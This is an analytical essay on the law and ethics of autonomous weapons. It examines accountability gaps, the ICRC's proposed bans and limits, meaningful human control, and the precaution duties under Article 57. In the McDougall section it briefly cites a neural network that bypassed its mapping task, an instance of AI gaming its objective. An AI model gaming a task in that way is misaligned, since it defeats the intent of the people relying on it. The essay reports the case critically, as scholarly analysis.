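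Homing torpedoes come a little closer. CNAS (2021) traces the history of American weapons with autonomous functions back to the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo from the Second World War. It listened for a submarine and steered towards the sound, so it did have a simple target profile. Typically, though, an aircrew dropped it where they had just seen a submarine dive. The torpedo had to relocate, within minutes, a target that humans had already found, and few civilians were likely to be underwater nearby.

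Naval close-in guns are the best precedent for target profiles. In automatic mode, the Phalanx fires at whatever matches its settings for speed and altitude. But it only defends one ship at short range, very few harmless objects behave like an incoming missile, and the crew can switch it off. Even defensive weapons can make terrible mistakes. Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, points out that an autonomous air defence system can engage a civilian airliner.

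In its *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), the United States distinguishes weapons that use autonomy to carry out an operator's intent to strike a specific target or target group from weapons that use it to engage specific targets the operator "did not know of" at activation. A cruise missile is in the first group, and a Fido usually is too. A Phalanx in automatic mode and a loitering munition are both in the second, but the munition may engage a target an hour after launch and far from the person who launched it.

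Schmitt himself says in his article that Human Rights Watch was right to leave fire-and-forget missiles out of its report, since they "differ qualitatively" from fully autonomous weapons. If he is right, the fact that these missiles are lawful does not by itself show that weapons that search for targets are lawful.

Some fielded weapons are closer to the disputed case. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, lists three: a fire-and-forget weapon that destroys radar stations, the Brimstone anti-armour missile and a South Korean sentry gun in the Demilitarized Zone. It suggests that their status is one of "normative ambiguity", which a legal manual could remove. Brimstone's history also counts against treating the modes of attack as interchangeable. The original missile could search for armoured vehicles with its own radar. After experience in Afghanistan, Britain added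 laser guidance so that a person could pick out the target when civilians or friendly troops were close by.

The ICRC says that forces have generally used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places where civilians are absent or kept out, and that these limits are now loosening. States may have accepted the older weapons because of those limits rather than because a human pressed the button.

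The landmine may be the closest parallel. A person lays it and leaves, and it later explodes under whoever or whatever sets it off. The general rules of attack bind the person who lays it, as premise 3 requires. Most states nonetheless decided that these rules were not enough and banned anti-personnel mines by treaty. The United States and Russia never joined, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently withdrawn. The ban is consistent with premise 3, but it shows that states can accept that the same rules apply to everyone and still want an extra rule for a particular weapon.

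### Kendall's case against a ban

Kendall, who has also worked as a human rights lawyer, gave the equivalence argument its best-known slogan while he was still in office. "You don't enforce laws against machines; you enforce them against people," he told the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2023, as Defense One's *Humans must be accountable for AI in war, Air Force secretary says* reported. This is premise 1. But he also said the challenge was "to find a way to hold people accountable for what the AI does", which suggests he did not think anyone had found one yet.

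Frank Kendall's 2026 book, *Lethal Autonomy*, offers an alternative to banning autonomous weapons. In an extract published by Breaking Defense, *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, he proposes holding the responsible people accountable "regardless of the tools they employ". He sees no reason why the law could not apply to people who unleash indiscriminate autonomous weapons on innocent people. He admits that lawyers would still have to work out whom to hold accountable, and suggests candidates ranging from designers to politicians.

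Kendall doubts that anyone could verify a ban on fully autonomous weapons. A weapon under human control differs from a fully autonomous one in having a mechanism that waits for a person's decision. He calls this mechanism a trigger, which in modern electronics is a switch, usually digital and often far from the weapon. States seem willing to automate everything up to the trigger. A government could then cheat just by including a way for the software to close the switch. Inspectors could catch this only with extremely detailed design information and very intrusive inspections, which states would not allow and which would be almost impossible to carry out.

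This is a serious objection to a treaty that permits a weapon with a human in the loop and bans the same weapon without one. It is weaker against limits on where, for how long and against what a military may use autonomous weapons, because breaches could leave evidence on the battlefield. Kendall also holds the ban to a stricter standard than his own alternative. He acknowledges that states do not enforce the law of armed conflict consistently, but values it for setting agreed limits. A ban that was hard to verify might do some good by setting such limits too.

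The switch also makes accountability harder. If inspectors cannot tell whether a weapon can fire without human approval, investigators may not be able to tell afterwards whether a human approved a particular strike. They would have to rely on records kept by the military under investigation.

Kendall treats the current standard as a minimum that nobody should relax, but he leaves open whether it should be higher. The law now accepts that some civilian deaths are inevitable in war. If machines are to make decisions about lethal engagement, he asks, "shouldn't we raise the bar for when that's acceptable?" His question would make little sense if launching an autonomous weapon were just another way of pulling a trigger.

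## The case that the same rules ask more of the person who launches

Some lawyers accept that the same rules bind the person who fires and the person who launches, but argue that the person who launches must take more care to comply with them. On this view, someone who gives up the chance to check the target just before the strike has to make up for it beforehand. That might mean finding out what else in the area looks like a tank, who uses the road and at what hours, and how often the weapon makes mistakes.

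The ICRC has worked out this position in the most detail. It treats the launch as the start of every attack the weapon goes on to make, because a human can judge those attacks only before the weapon starts choosing targets. It would therefore have the user assess every possible strike in advance. Nobody could do that for a weapon that roams a busy city all day, and the ICRC concludes that it is possible only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

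Schmitt and Thurnher also thought that a launch requires more forethought than a shot, but they would judge whether each launch was reasonable. The ICRC wants a treaty to set many of the limits in advance. It deliberately leaves aside whether anyone could be held accountable for a launch as easily as for a shot.

### Two proposed bans

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It compares using one to firing blind, and considers such weapons already unlawful because existing law prohibits weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military objective. Its main examples are complex swarms, in which drones reacting to one another may behave in ways nobody programmed, and weapons that keep learning after launch.

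A commander could forecast the effects of such a swarm only as probabilities, and the ICRC doubts that this is enough to reasonably anticipate them. But artillery crews also work with probabilities, since shells land in a spread around the aiming point. The better objection is that the swarm's probabilities may be unknown in surroundings where nobody has tested it.

The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. A tank remains a military target, but a soldier can gain legal protection within seconds by surrendering or collapsing from a wound. A soldier laying down a rifle may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoot. Even governments disagree about what some signals mean. The United States and Canada regard a white flag as a request to talk, while France and Belgium regard it as surrender.

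Whether a civilian may be attacked sometimes depends on motive. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian stealing weapons from a military base loses civilian protection during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is to sell the weapons for profit. No target profile could distinguish between the two cases, although a human sentry might not be able to either.

The wording in the ICRC's August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would ban weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and weapons with a target profile that represents a person. A weapon that recognises tanks would remain lawful, even though its strikes usually kill the crew. A tank's crew may also be trying to surrender, so the ban would only partly solve the problem.

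### Limits on the remaining weapons

The ICRC would restrict all other autonomous weapons. Each restriction makes up for something that the person launching does not know.

| Proposed restriction | What the person launching does not know |
|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships | How people will be using the object when the weapon strikes |
| A limited duration | What will have changed since the launch |
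| A limited area | What else the weapon might come across |
| A limited number of strikes | Whether each further strike will still be worth the harm it causes |
| Only situations without civilians or civilian objects | Who or what will be near the target |
| Supervision, with the ability to step in and deactivate the weapon | Anything that people learn only after the launch |

The restriction on targets matters because many objects are military only temporarily. A bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front, but not once it goes back to carrying civilians, and the person who launches cannot know which trip the bus will be on when the weapon finds it. A tank's function is much more stable, and a tank is also harder to confuse with something civilian.

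The ICRC only briefly explains its limit on the number of strikes. The limit seems to follow from proportionality, because the military advantage of destroying identical objects changes as the battle develops. If destroying the first radar on a coast opens a path for aircraft, destroying the tenth may achieve almost nothing. The ICRC would let a user weigh several strikes together if they form one finite attack, for instance on a single air-defence system. Otherwise the user has to justify each strike separately, which gets harder as the number of strikes grows.

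Supervision is the only one of these measures that lets people use new information, such as a report that refugees have entered the area. The ICRC asks for supervision "to the maximum extent feasible". A weapon that nobody can supervise would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, which would eventually end the danger but wouldn't protect refugees who arrive before then.

### How much human involvement the existing rules require

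Boulanin and colleagues tried to derive the necessary human role from the existing rules instead of proposing new ones. They began with what the rules presuppose, and found three conditions:

- The user can reliably foresee the weapon's effects.
- The user can administer the weapon while it operates, so that its effects stay within the law.
- Investigators can trace what the weapon did to particular people.

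They then asked who must comply with the rules, what that person must judge rather than leave to a machine, when, and in relation to which places. The answers have to be considered together. For instance, it may be acceptable to identify a target by its radar signature, to let an hour pass before the strike, or to search a wide area, but a weapon that does all three may leave its user unable to foresee what it will hit.

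The method did not produce a general answer, because governments and experts disagree about what the law regulates. Some think it regulates only effects, so an army may divide the work between people and machines however it likes if the results are lawful. On this view, if a weapon could reliably recognise wounded soldiers and spare them, no human would need to check for them. Others think the law also requires humans to make certain judgments themselves, such as whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, no matter how good the machines become.

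Boulanin and colleagues do not settle this dispute, but they point out that both sides expect the user to foresee whether the weapon could have unlawful effects. This is good evidence that the rules require more of a person who launches an autonomous weapon than of a rifleman, who is looking at the target and has far less to foresee. It does not show how much more they require, or that the ICRC has put the limits in the right places.

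They recommended that governments work through concrete scenarios. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, launched a collection of such scenarios in July 2026. *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Puscas, 2026) presents the collection as a reference tool for states.

### Meaningful human control at the Pentagon

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for AI in targeting. In his view, control is generally meaningful if a human keeps "the ability to understand and shape" the system's outcomes.

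Other definitions require more. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts, proposed requiring a commander or operator to be fully aware of the situation in the target area, have time to deliberate about the target, and have a means of quickly aborting the attack. DiNapoli compares four earlier definitions, and all except the one from CNAS require an ability to intervene. He drops that requirement because it would conflict with how states already use weapons.

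In his account, people can control a system by designing and testing it, by operating it, or by supervising it, and less control in one of these roles requires more in another. He compares this to a father walking through a park with two four-year-olds, his own and a neighbour's. The father can trust his own child to stop at the road because he has spent years teaching the child to do so, but he may have to grab the neighbour's child by the hand. Testing a weapon is supposed to serve the same purpose as those years of teaching.

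The comparison is helpful, but it also shows a limit of testing. The father still has to look for cars, however well he has taught his child. Similarly, the person launching a weapon can learn from tests how often it mistakes an excavator for a tank, but not whether there are excavators in the valley this morning. More testing cannot fully make up for that missing knowledge, and limits on area, duration and targets address the gap more directly.

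DiNapoli also argues that the United States already applies the standard in practice while rejecting its name. American officials want weapons to carry out their users' intentions, and he asks how weapons could do that without control. He suspects these officials read "control" too narrowly, as manual control.

Suppose that the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", from Directive 3000.09, and two versions of meaningful human control applied to all four acts described at the start. The results would be roughly these:

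| Act | Appropriate human judgment | Meaningful human control (DiNapoli) | Meaningful human control (ICRAC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle shot | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Remotely piloted drone strike | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted if the crew knows enough about the area |
| Cruise missile fired at fixed coordinates | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted only if someone can watch the target and abort |
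| Loitering munition that finds its own target | Permitted after testing and review | Permitted if people understand it well and can shape its effects | Probably forbidden, as nobody deliberates about the particular target |

The Pentagon's standard and DiNapoli's would permit the same four acts, but they might differ on a system that nobody understands. DiNapoli imagines an analyst who asks an AI platform for ten priority targets. If even the developers do not know how the platform produces its list, the analyst has only an illusion of control. But the directive also requires that trained operators can readily understand a weapon's controls and displays, so for weapons the difference is small.

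DiNapoli's proposal would change more for software that finds or recommends targets. The directive covers such software only if it is part of a weapon, but he would require meaningful human control over it even when it is not. This could affect a conventional strike, in which a pilot attacks a building because a program recommended the target.

The effect of requiring "meaningful human control" therefore depends on how the phrase is defined. DiNapoli's definition would leave current American weapons practice almost unchanged, while ICRAC's would rule out some cruise missile strikes that few lawyers object to. The ICRC's current proposals would not apply to the rifle, the piloted drone or the cruise missile, because a human has chosen the target. They would allow a loitering munition to hunt radars for a short time in an area without civilians.

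### New law, and useful defences

One objection is that the ICRC is presenting new law as an interpretation of the old. Its recommendation to confine autonomous weapons to targets such as tanks, in places without civilians, is clearly stricter than existing law, which allows an attack on a bus full of soldiers and does not confine attacks to places without civilians. The ICRC nonetheless describes its recommendations as grounded in existing rules, and thinks that a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already produce many of the limits.

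The ICRC admitted as much in its August paper, where it called for limits that go beyond existing law where necessary and urged states not to "merely restate" the current rules. It was responding to a draft that lacked both the ban on targeting people and the restriction to objects that are military by nature. So the objection is correct about several of the limits. That is no reason for states to reject them, but it matters for anyone judging a launch today. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon after enemy lorries in an empty desert may not be breaking any existing rule, even though the ICRC's treaty would forbid it.

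States have set similar limits before. The ICRC points out that the Convention on Cluster Munitions permits certain weapons that release fewer than ten explosive submunitions, provided that each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object and can destroy or deactivate itself. These conditions limit the type of target, the number of strikes and how long the danger lasts, much as the ICRC now proposes for autonomous weapons.

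DiNapoli argues for going beyond existing law on other grounds. He thinks human involvement should do more than secure compliance. In his example, an autonomous drone lawfully kills a group of fighters and several civilians nearby, when a human might have waited a block until the fighters were alone. The example is weak because, if waiting was feasible and had no downside, the duty to take precautions arguably required it already.

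Boulanin and colleagues report that some governments raise a more practical objection, that a legal requirement for active supervision might outlaw fire-and-forget missiles, which nobody can recall. Supervisors may also add little when a defensive gun has to react at machine speed. DiNapoli quotes a former operator of C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, as saying that the time available begins to reach the limits of human reaction.

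The ICRC's proposals withstand most of these objections. They do not cover a missile that locks on to a target someone has already chosen, and they require supervision only as far as feasible. Incoming missiles and rockets are military by nature. A supervisor too slow to prevent a gun's first burst may still be able to switch the gun off before the next.

These rules would restrict two other kinds of defence more severely. The ban on targeting people would prohibit a sentry gun that fires by itself at people crossing a fortified border, however carefully its owners had fenced and marked the area. A gun that defends a city against drones has to operate where civilians are present. Read literally, the ICRC's limit on situations of use would forbid its autonomous mode, even if switching that mode off would let more drones reach those civilians. A treaty would need to make an exception for city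 defences, or define the relevant area as the airspace where the gun engages its targets and the ground where its shells and the wreckage may fall.

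## The case that the comparison leaves nobody to answer

The equivalence argument and the ICRC's stricter view both hold people responsible for a launch. Other critics doubt that it is fair to blame the person who launches an autonomous weapon for what it does afterwards. If they are right, the comparison with a rifleman fails on the point that matters most to victims, because nobody can answer for the machine's bad shot as a rifleman can for his own.

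### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

In the best-known version of this argument, *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misread the situation. It has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a prosecutor could charge when there is no pilot.

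His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can normally bear just responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly bear the blame for a killing that the weapon itself chose.
3. The commander who sent the weapon out cannot fairly bear it either.
4. The weapon cannot bear it, because nobody can punish a machine.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

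Sparrow defends the opening premise mainly as a matter of respect. He argues that killing enemies when nobody will answer for it treats them "like vermin", and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that every war has accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes it "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible.

Programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever uses it anyway takes over the responsibility. A weapon that learns may also act in ways its programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming them for this to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

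Sparrow thinks that punishing a machine would require making it suffer, and in a way that would make us feel remorse if we had punished the wrong one. A machine capable of such suffering would be a moral person. Sending it to war would then be no better than sending a soldier, which defeats the purpose of building it. Cogley calls Sparrow's argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*.

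That leaves the commander, and Sparrow himself raises the obvious argument for holding the commander responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and answers for the people they kill. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon, knowing that it may go wrong, accepts a risk in the same way. Sparrow concedes that this analogy may be close enough if "autonomous" means only that the weapon is sometimes unpredictable. He rejects it for weapons that really choose their own targets, because the commander's orders then influence what the weapon does but don't determine it.

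The argument therefore depends mainly on a premise that Sparrow sets out before he considers any of the candidates for responsibility. He holds that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for its actions. He uses "autonomous" in a much stronger sense than the Pentagon does, to describe a machine with something like beliefs, desires and values, which it revises as it learns. Without that premise about responsibility, the commander is in the same position as the artillery officer.

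Sparrow accepts this consequence. He writes that existing autonomous weapons remain analogous to other long-range weapons that may go awry. His survey of such weapons includes LOCAAS, an American munition meant to search 33 square miles for its own targets. So his main argument does not excuse an officer whose loitering munition mistakes an excavator for a tank.

The premise is doubtful even for much more capable machines. A man who hires a killer answers for the murder, although the killer freely chose to commit it. A general who sends a unit notorious for shooting prisoners to guard a prison camp is at fault even without ordering any shooting. Both are to blame for their own decision to send someone else, given what they knew, and a commander who launches an autonomous aircraft makes the same kind of decision.

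Sparrow also objects that it is odd to treat "smart" weapons as merely risky, since people expect them to be more reliable than ordinary bombs. But a weapon can be more accurate than artillery and still have a known error rate that its user accepts.

The reply about accepted risk makes commanders answer for taking a risk, so it gives no reason to blame a commander who had good evidence that the aircraft would respect a surrender. If it killed surrendering soldiers anyway, their families would have nobody to blame. Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who makes choices that no commander controls but is too young to bear the full blame for them. He thinks it would be unfair to make the commander answer for those choices.

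Sparrow says in passing that part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines is that nobody takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed. This complaint applies better than the article's main argument to the weapons armies have now, because it covers a munition that searches for anything matching a target profile, whether or not the munition has beliefs. It is also in tension with his concession about existing weapons.

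### Harm that nobody foresaw

In *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, Human Rights Watch makes a legal argument that does not depend on machines having values of their own. It concedes that people who deploy an autonomous weapon to kill civilians commit a crime. It finds a gap in accountability when the weapon attacks civilians, or soldiers who are out of the fight, and its operator neither intended nor foresaw the attack. Docherty called this the "more likely and troublesome scenario" in her 2016 *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, delivered for the organisation.

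*Mind the Gap* then considers command responsibility, under which superiors are liable if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It finds four obstacles:

- A machine cannot have criminal intent, so it has committed no crime for which its commander could be liable.
- The commander may have had no warning. It is unclear, for instance, whether one robot's unlawful attack would put a commander on notice about every robot with the same software.
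- The commander cannot punish a machine, and may be unable to stop one that acts faster than a person can.
- The commander may have no effective control over the machine, for example once communications fail.

Some of these obstacles arise only if the weapon counts as a subordinate. The fact that shells cannot commit crimes does not excuse an artillery officer. Human Rights Watch answers that it makes no difference whether the machine counts as a soldier or a weapon, since the operator is unlikely to have foreseen the deaths. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether the operator foresaw them.

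*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* (McDougall, 2019) sets out a reply from Dunlap and the legal scholar Timothy McFarland. Dunlap argues that deploying a weapon that one expects to attack in unforeseeable ways is itself a punishable breach. McFarland adds that if nobody could take the necessary precautions, the launch was illegal, and if somebody did take them, those precautions were a form of control, so there is no accountability gap.

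McDougall, who represented Australia in negotiations over war crimes involving particular weapons, thinks this reply assumes too much. The law does not demand perfect weapons, and no army can test software exhaustively. A weapon could pass its legal review, be deployed with every precaution, and still do something that never appeared in testing. She cites research at Stanford and Google on a neural network that turned aerial photographs into street maps and back. The network bypassed the task, which nobody had instructed it not to do. Schmitt once called robots that take on a life of their own "an invention of Hollywood", but McDougall notes that he later worried about very advanced systems learning the "wrong lesson".

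So careful people could launch a weapon that then kills civilians, and no court could convict them. But those deaths might be lawful. The law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, and a rifleman who reasonably mistakes a farmer for a fighter has arguably broken no rule. If the same standard applies to a launch, some of what critics call an accountability gap is harm that the law already tolerates from ordinary weapons.

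McDougall reports that some writers are untroubled for a similar reason, because a soldier who kills a civilian out of fatigue or fear is not guilty of a war crime that requires intent either. This supports the equivalence argument, but uncomfortably, since it makes the two people equal by letting both go free. The comparison also leaves out scale, because a tired soldier's mistake is usually limited to that soldier, while a software fault could recur in every weapon that runs the software.

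Docherty's remedy is to require human control over selecting and engaging targets in individual attacks, which would in effect put a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch wants a ban to achieve this, and doubts that rules confining the weapons to safe places would last. It recalls that supporters of cluster munitions used to defend them by citing a lone military target in a desert, yet even generally responsible armies used the weapons widely in populated areas. This is a fair warning about Schmitt's tanks in the desert, although it concerns what armies will do rather than who answers for it. Human Rights Watch was still pressing for a treaty days before the Review Conference opened, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

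### Swarms and jammed drones

In a newer argument, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that the law treats each attack as the result of a discrete human decision, but that some weapons already in use no longer work that way. In a swarm, interactions among drones and sensors determine the target, so there is no single judgment behind a strike. When jamming cuts a drone off from its pilot, the pilot has no further input, and investigators may be unable to find out what the drone's sensors detected.

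He presents this as an answer to Schmitt. He doubts that a legal framework built on individual intent can work when humans play no part in the drone's choice. He says the operators behind a deadly Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia in July "selected a target category, not a victim". He also argues that soldiers have handed so much of their thinking to machines that the idea of a distinct human soldier making a deliberate choice is becoming an "obsolete legal fiction".

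He is right that nobody chose the victims, but launching a swarm is still a discrete decision. An officer who orders a barrage on a wood also makes one decision, without choosing where each shell lands or who is standing there, and few people would deny that the officer is responsible.

One of his own examples supports the same conclusion. In 2024 a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that after a launch "we know everything will be dead" within the chosen area. Anyone who launches a weapon knowing this has a very good idea of what it will do. If the person who launched the swarm had known there were farmers in the field, that person would have been easier to blame than a rifleman who fired in a panic.

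The argument about jamming is stronger because evidence from a jammed drone can be lost. Castellanos-Jankiewicz accepts that an attack by such a drone could still break the law, but expects accountability to be "elusive". If the drone destroys itself and never transmits what its sensors recorded, a commander can say that its behaviour was unforeseeable, and investigators may have no way to disprove this. They might still have the mission settings and the intelligence the unit used before the launch, which could show whether the launch was reckless, but not why the drone hit what it did.

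His argument is therefore stronger against the claim that investigators can hold both people to account equally easily than against the claim that the same rules bind them. He wants enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them.

### Whether the gap is a reason for a ban

McDougall accepts that an accountability gap could exist but denies that it should determine whether states ban autonomous weapons. She argues that states normally prohibit a weapon first and then make its use a crime. Every weapon-specific war crime in the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, rests on an earlier prohibition. Banning a weapon because courts cannot convict its users would reverse that order.

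She also thinks the argument would require states to ban human soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians unlawfully in circumstances where no court could convict anyone. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a culprit for every unlawful death, but it is less effective against Sparrow, who objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

McDougall also argues that states could close the gap by changing the law. The legal scholar Neha Jain would prosecute commanders who were grossly careless in authorising a weapon for an operation. Geoffrey Corn, another legal scholar, would place responsibility on the officials who bought and fielded it. McDougall points out that both proposals require carelessness, so neither covers deaths that follow a careful launch. Hin-Yan Liu, who builds on Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers, would make it a crime to introduce such weapons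 into battle at all. That would close the gap, but McDougall regards it as in effect a ban on the weapons.

This reply works better against Human Rights Watch than against Sparrow. If the problem is that people can escape liability under present law, as Human Rights Watch argues, legislators can change the law. They can also make a careful commander punishable, but Sparrow's objection was that such punishment would be unfair, and changing the law does not make it fair. The reply succeeds fully only if it is fair to punish someone for knowingly accepting a small risk when the harm then occurs. Countries sometimes punish people without proof of fault, though usually for lesser offences than war crimes.

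McDougall leaves policymakers to decide whether to tolerate the risk that civilians die unlawfully even after every proper check. She suspects that the debate about accountability is largely a way of arguing about wider disagreements over autonomous weapons. She says people who object to machines killing humans are "not well served" by arguments about a gap in accountability.

### The objection to machines killing people

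The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a December 3 post on the organisation's law and policy blog, states that objection in its title and calls for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. The objection would stand even if accountability were perfect. A state could keep complete records of every strike, try every officer who launched a weapon unlawfully and compensate every family, but a machine would still have selected the people who died.

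Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit in training who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, argues the point at length in *The machines must not choose who dies*, on the same blog. He grants that a human may authorise the weapon's deployment, but writes that at the moment of death no one "holds that death in conscience and chooses it". He treats this as separate from whether the weapon is accurate or reliable.

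Human Rights Watch objects that autonomous weapons violate human dignity because machines cannot understand or respect the value of a life. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljarić, warned that humanity is "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". The ICRC's August paper also gives practical reasons for banning autonomous weapons aimed at people, including the danger that police forces would use them.

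A weakness of the argument from dignity is that a bullet does not understand the value of a life either. The argument works only if the machine makes a decision in some sense that a bullet does not, which defenders of the equivalence argument deny. Owuamanam's version avoids this problem because he objects to the absence of a human choice, whatever the machine does.

A different difficulty with his version is that gunners who shell a trench do not hold each death in conscience either, and planners who send a cruise missile to a headquarters never have to "look the killing in the eye". A possible answer is that the gunners have at least judged that the people in that trench are enemies, while the person who launches an autonomous weapon has judged only a description of what to attack. On that reading, the objection is strongest against weapons that search for people over a long period, and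 weak against a naval gun that shoots down missiles.

If the objection is treated as an absolute rule, it is also open to Schmitt's point that a ban could leave commanders with cruder weapons that kill more civilians. Owuamanam seems prepared to accept those deaths because he thinks talk of "acceptable risk" can obscure what people are really deciding, but the civilians who would be killed might reasonably disagree.

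## Whether the duties of an attacker can be met at the moment of launch

If the person who launches an autonomous weapon can meet every duty of an attacker beforehand, a civilian death an hour later may result from a lawful attack, as it can after a careful rifle shot. But people may be able to meet some of these duties only just before the strike. The weapon would then have to meet them itself, or the launch would break the law, whether or not a court could convict anyone for it.

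Most of the duties are in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol, which begins with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. The people who "plan or decide upon" an attack must check, as far as they can, that its targets are lawful. They must also choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and must not launch the attack if they expect that harm to be excessive. Someone must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it is unlawful. Attackers must also warn civilians if circumstances permit, and when several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

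The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye are among the states that have not joined the Protocol, while Russia and Ukraine are parties. States outside it must still follow customary law, the rules that states generally observe because they consider them binding. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) treats Article 57's provisions on attacks as part of current customary law. The Swedish aid organisation Diakonia traces the general duty to take precautions to Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of custom, and the ICRC's casebook matches Article 57 as a whole to Rules 15 to 21. Non-parties therefore have much the same duties. But customary law has no agreed treaty text, so an argument from the exact wording of Article 57 carries more weight for Ukraine than for the United States.

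### Who plans or decides

A rifleman who picks a target and fires has both decided upon the attack and carried it out. When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, Switzerland complained that the phrase "plan or decide upon" might burden junior soldiers with their superiors' responsibilities, and said it would apply the duties only to high commands. Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, replies by quoting the 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which records that a very large majority of delegations wanted a single provision for every situation, including close combat.

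Some parties nonetheless declared that certain precautions apply only at or above a particular level of command. A speaker in a talk published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) sees no basis for this in the text, and thinks the duties belong to whoever has the authority and the practical ability to take precautions.

This test works well for autonomous weapons, because the person who presses the button may not be the person who decides. *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Boutin, 2021) points out that commanders can assess a system's reliability before they deploy it and can ask for its technical specifications, whereas the operators who fire it may have little control. An operator who only carries out orders would still have to make whatever checks are feasible in that role. But for the purposes of this test, the person who launches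 the weapon is usually the officer who approves the mission.

Jensen extends the phrase much further, placing responsibility for precautions also on people who research, produce, review or approve a weapon. He concludes that a reading this broad "leaves no accountability gap". But it stretches the words too far, because an engineer who trained the recognition software three years ago was working before there was any attack to plan. Spreading the duty over so many people could also make it harder to establish whose checks failed.

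### What counts as the attack

The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in ...". With a rifle shot, the decision, the violence and the result are so close together that nobody needs to ask when the attack began or ended. With a loitering munition they may be an hour apart, and a swarm may strike many times after one launch, so the attack could be the launch, the whole mission or each engagement.

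*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* treats the launch as the attack, on the grounds that an act requires an actor and a weapon is not one. On this reading, the person who launches the weapon must complete every check by launch, and the law judges the launch on the information reasonably available at the time. Article 51 of the Protocol also forbids attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, so the launch must have one. An officer who sends a munition to search a valley for tanks can name a type of target and a place, but perhaps not one particular tank. Such a launch is indiscriminate unless a type of target is specific enough. States have long used weapons that search for radars, which suggests that they accept a type of target, at least where few civilian objects resemble it.

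If the attack is the whole mission, the duty to cancel or suspend it lasts until the final strike. The commander can also weigh the total civilian harm against the total military advantage, which is reasonable for an assault on a single air-defence site. Over a long mission, however, using these totals could make four tanks destroyed in the morning seem to justify a bus destroyed at noon. Article 51 prohibits the most obvious form of this, bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as one.

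If each engagement is a separate attack, the attacker must verify the target and judge proportionality each time. A rifleman can do both before every shot, but a person who launches an autonomous system does not know the particular targets and can only judge beforehand what effects the strikes might have. The ICRC has proposed limits on area and duration to keep those effects foreseeable.

Sari, in *Autonomous Lethal Drones / Autonóm, halálos drónok*, comes close to treating each engagement separately. He argues that if drones choose their own targets, their operators cannot finish verifying those targets at activation, because nobody yet knows what the targets will be. He concludes that the attack is lawful only if the drones can complete the verification themselves.

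The text of Article 57 best fits the reading that the attack is the whole mission. It treats the decision to launch an attack separately from the duty to suspend one, and "suspend" most naturally refers to something that has already begun. The Sanremo speaker describes precautions as a continuous duty that sometimes lasts into the execution of the attack. Even on this reading, most of the precautions fall to the person who launches, because in many missions nobody will be able to intervene later.

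### Verification

A rifleman verifies a target by looking at it and can wait for a better view. The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so a rifleman who remains unsure has to hold fire.

The person who launches an autonomous weapon can verify the area but not the object that the weapon will eventually strike. Reconnaissance may show where the enemy's vehicles are, who lives nearby and which civilian objects match the target profile.

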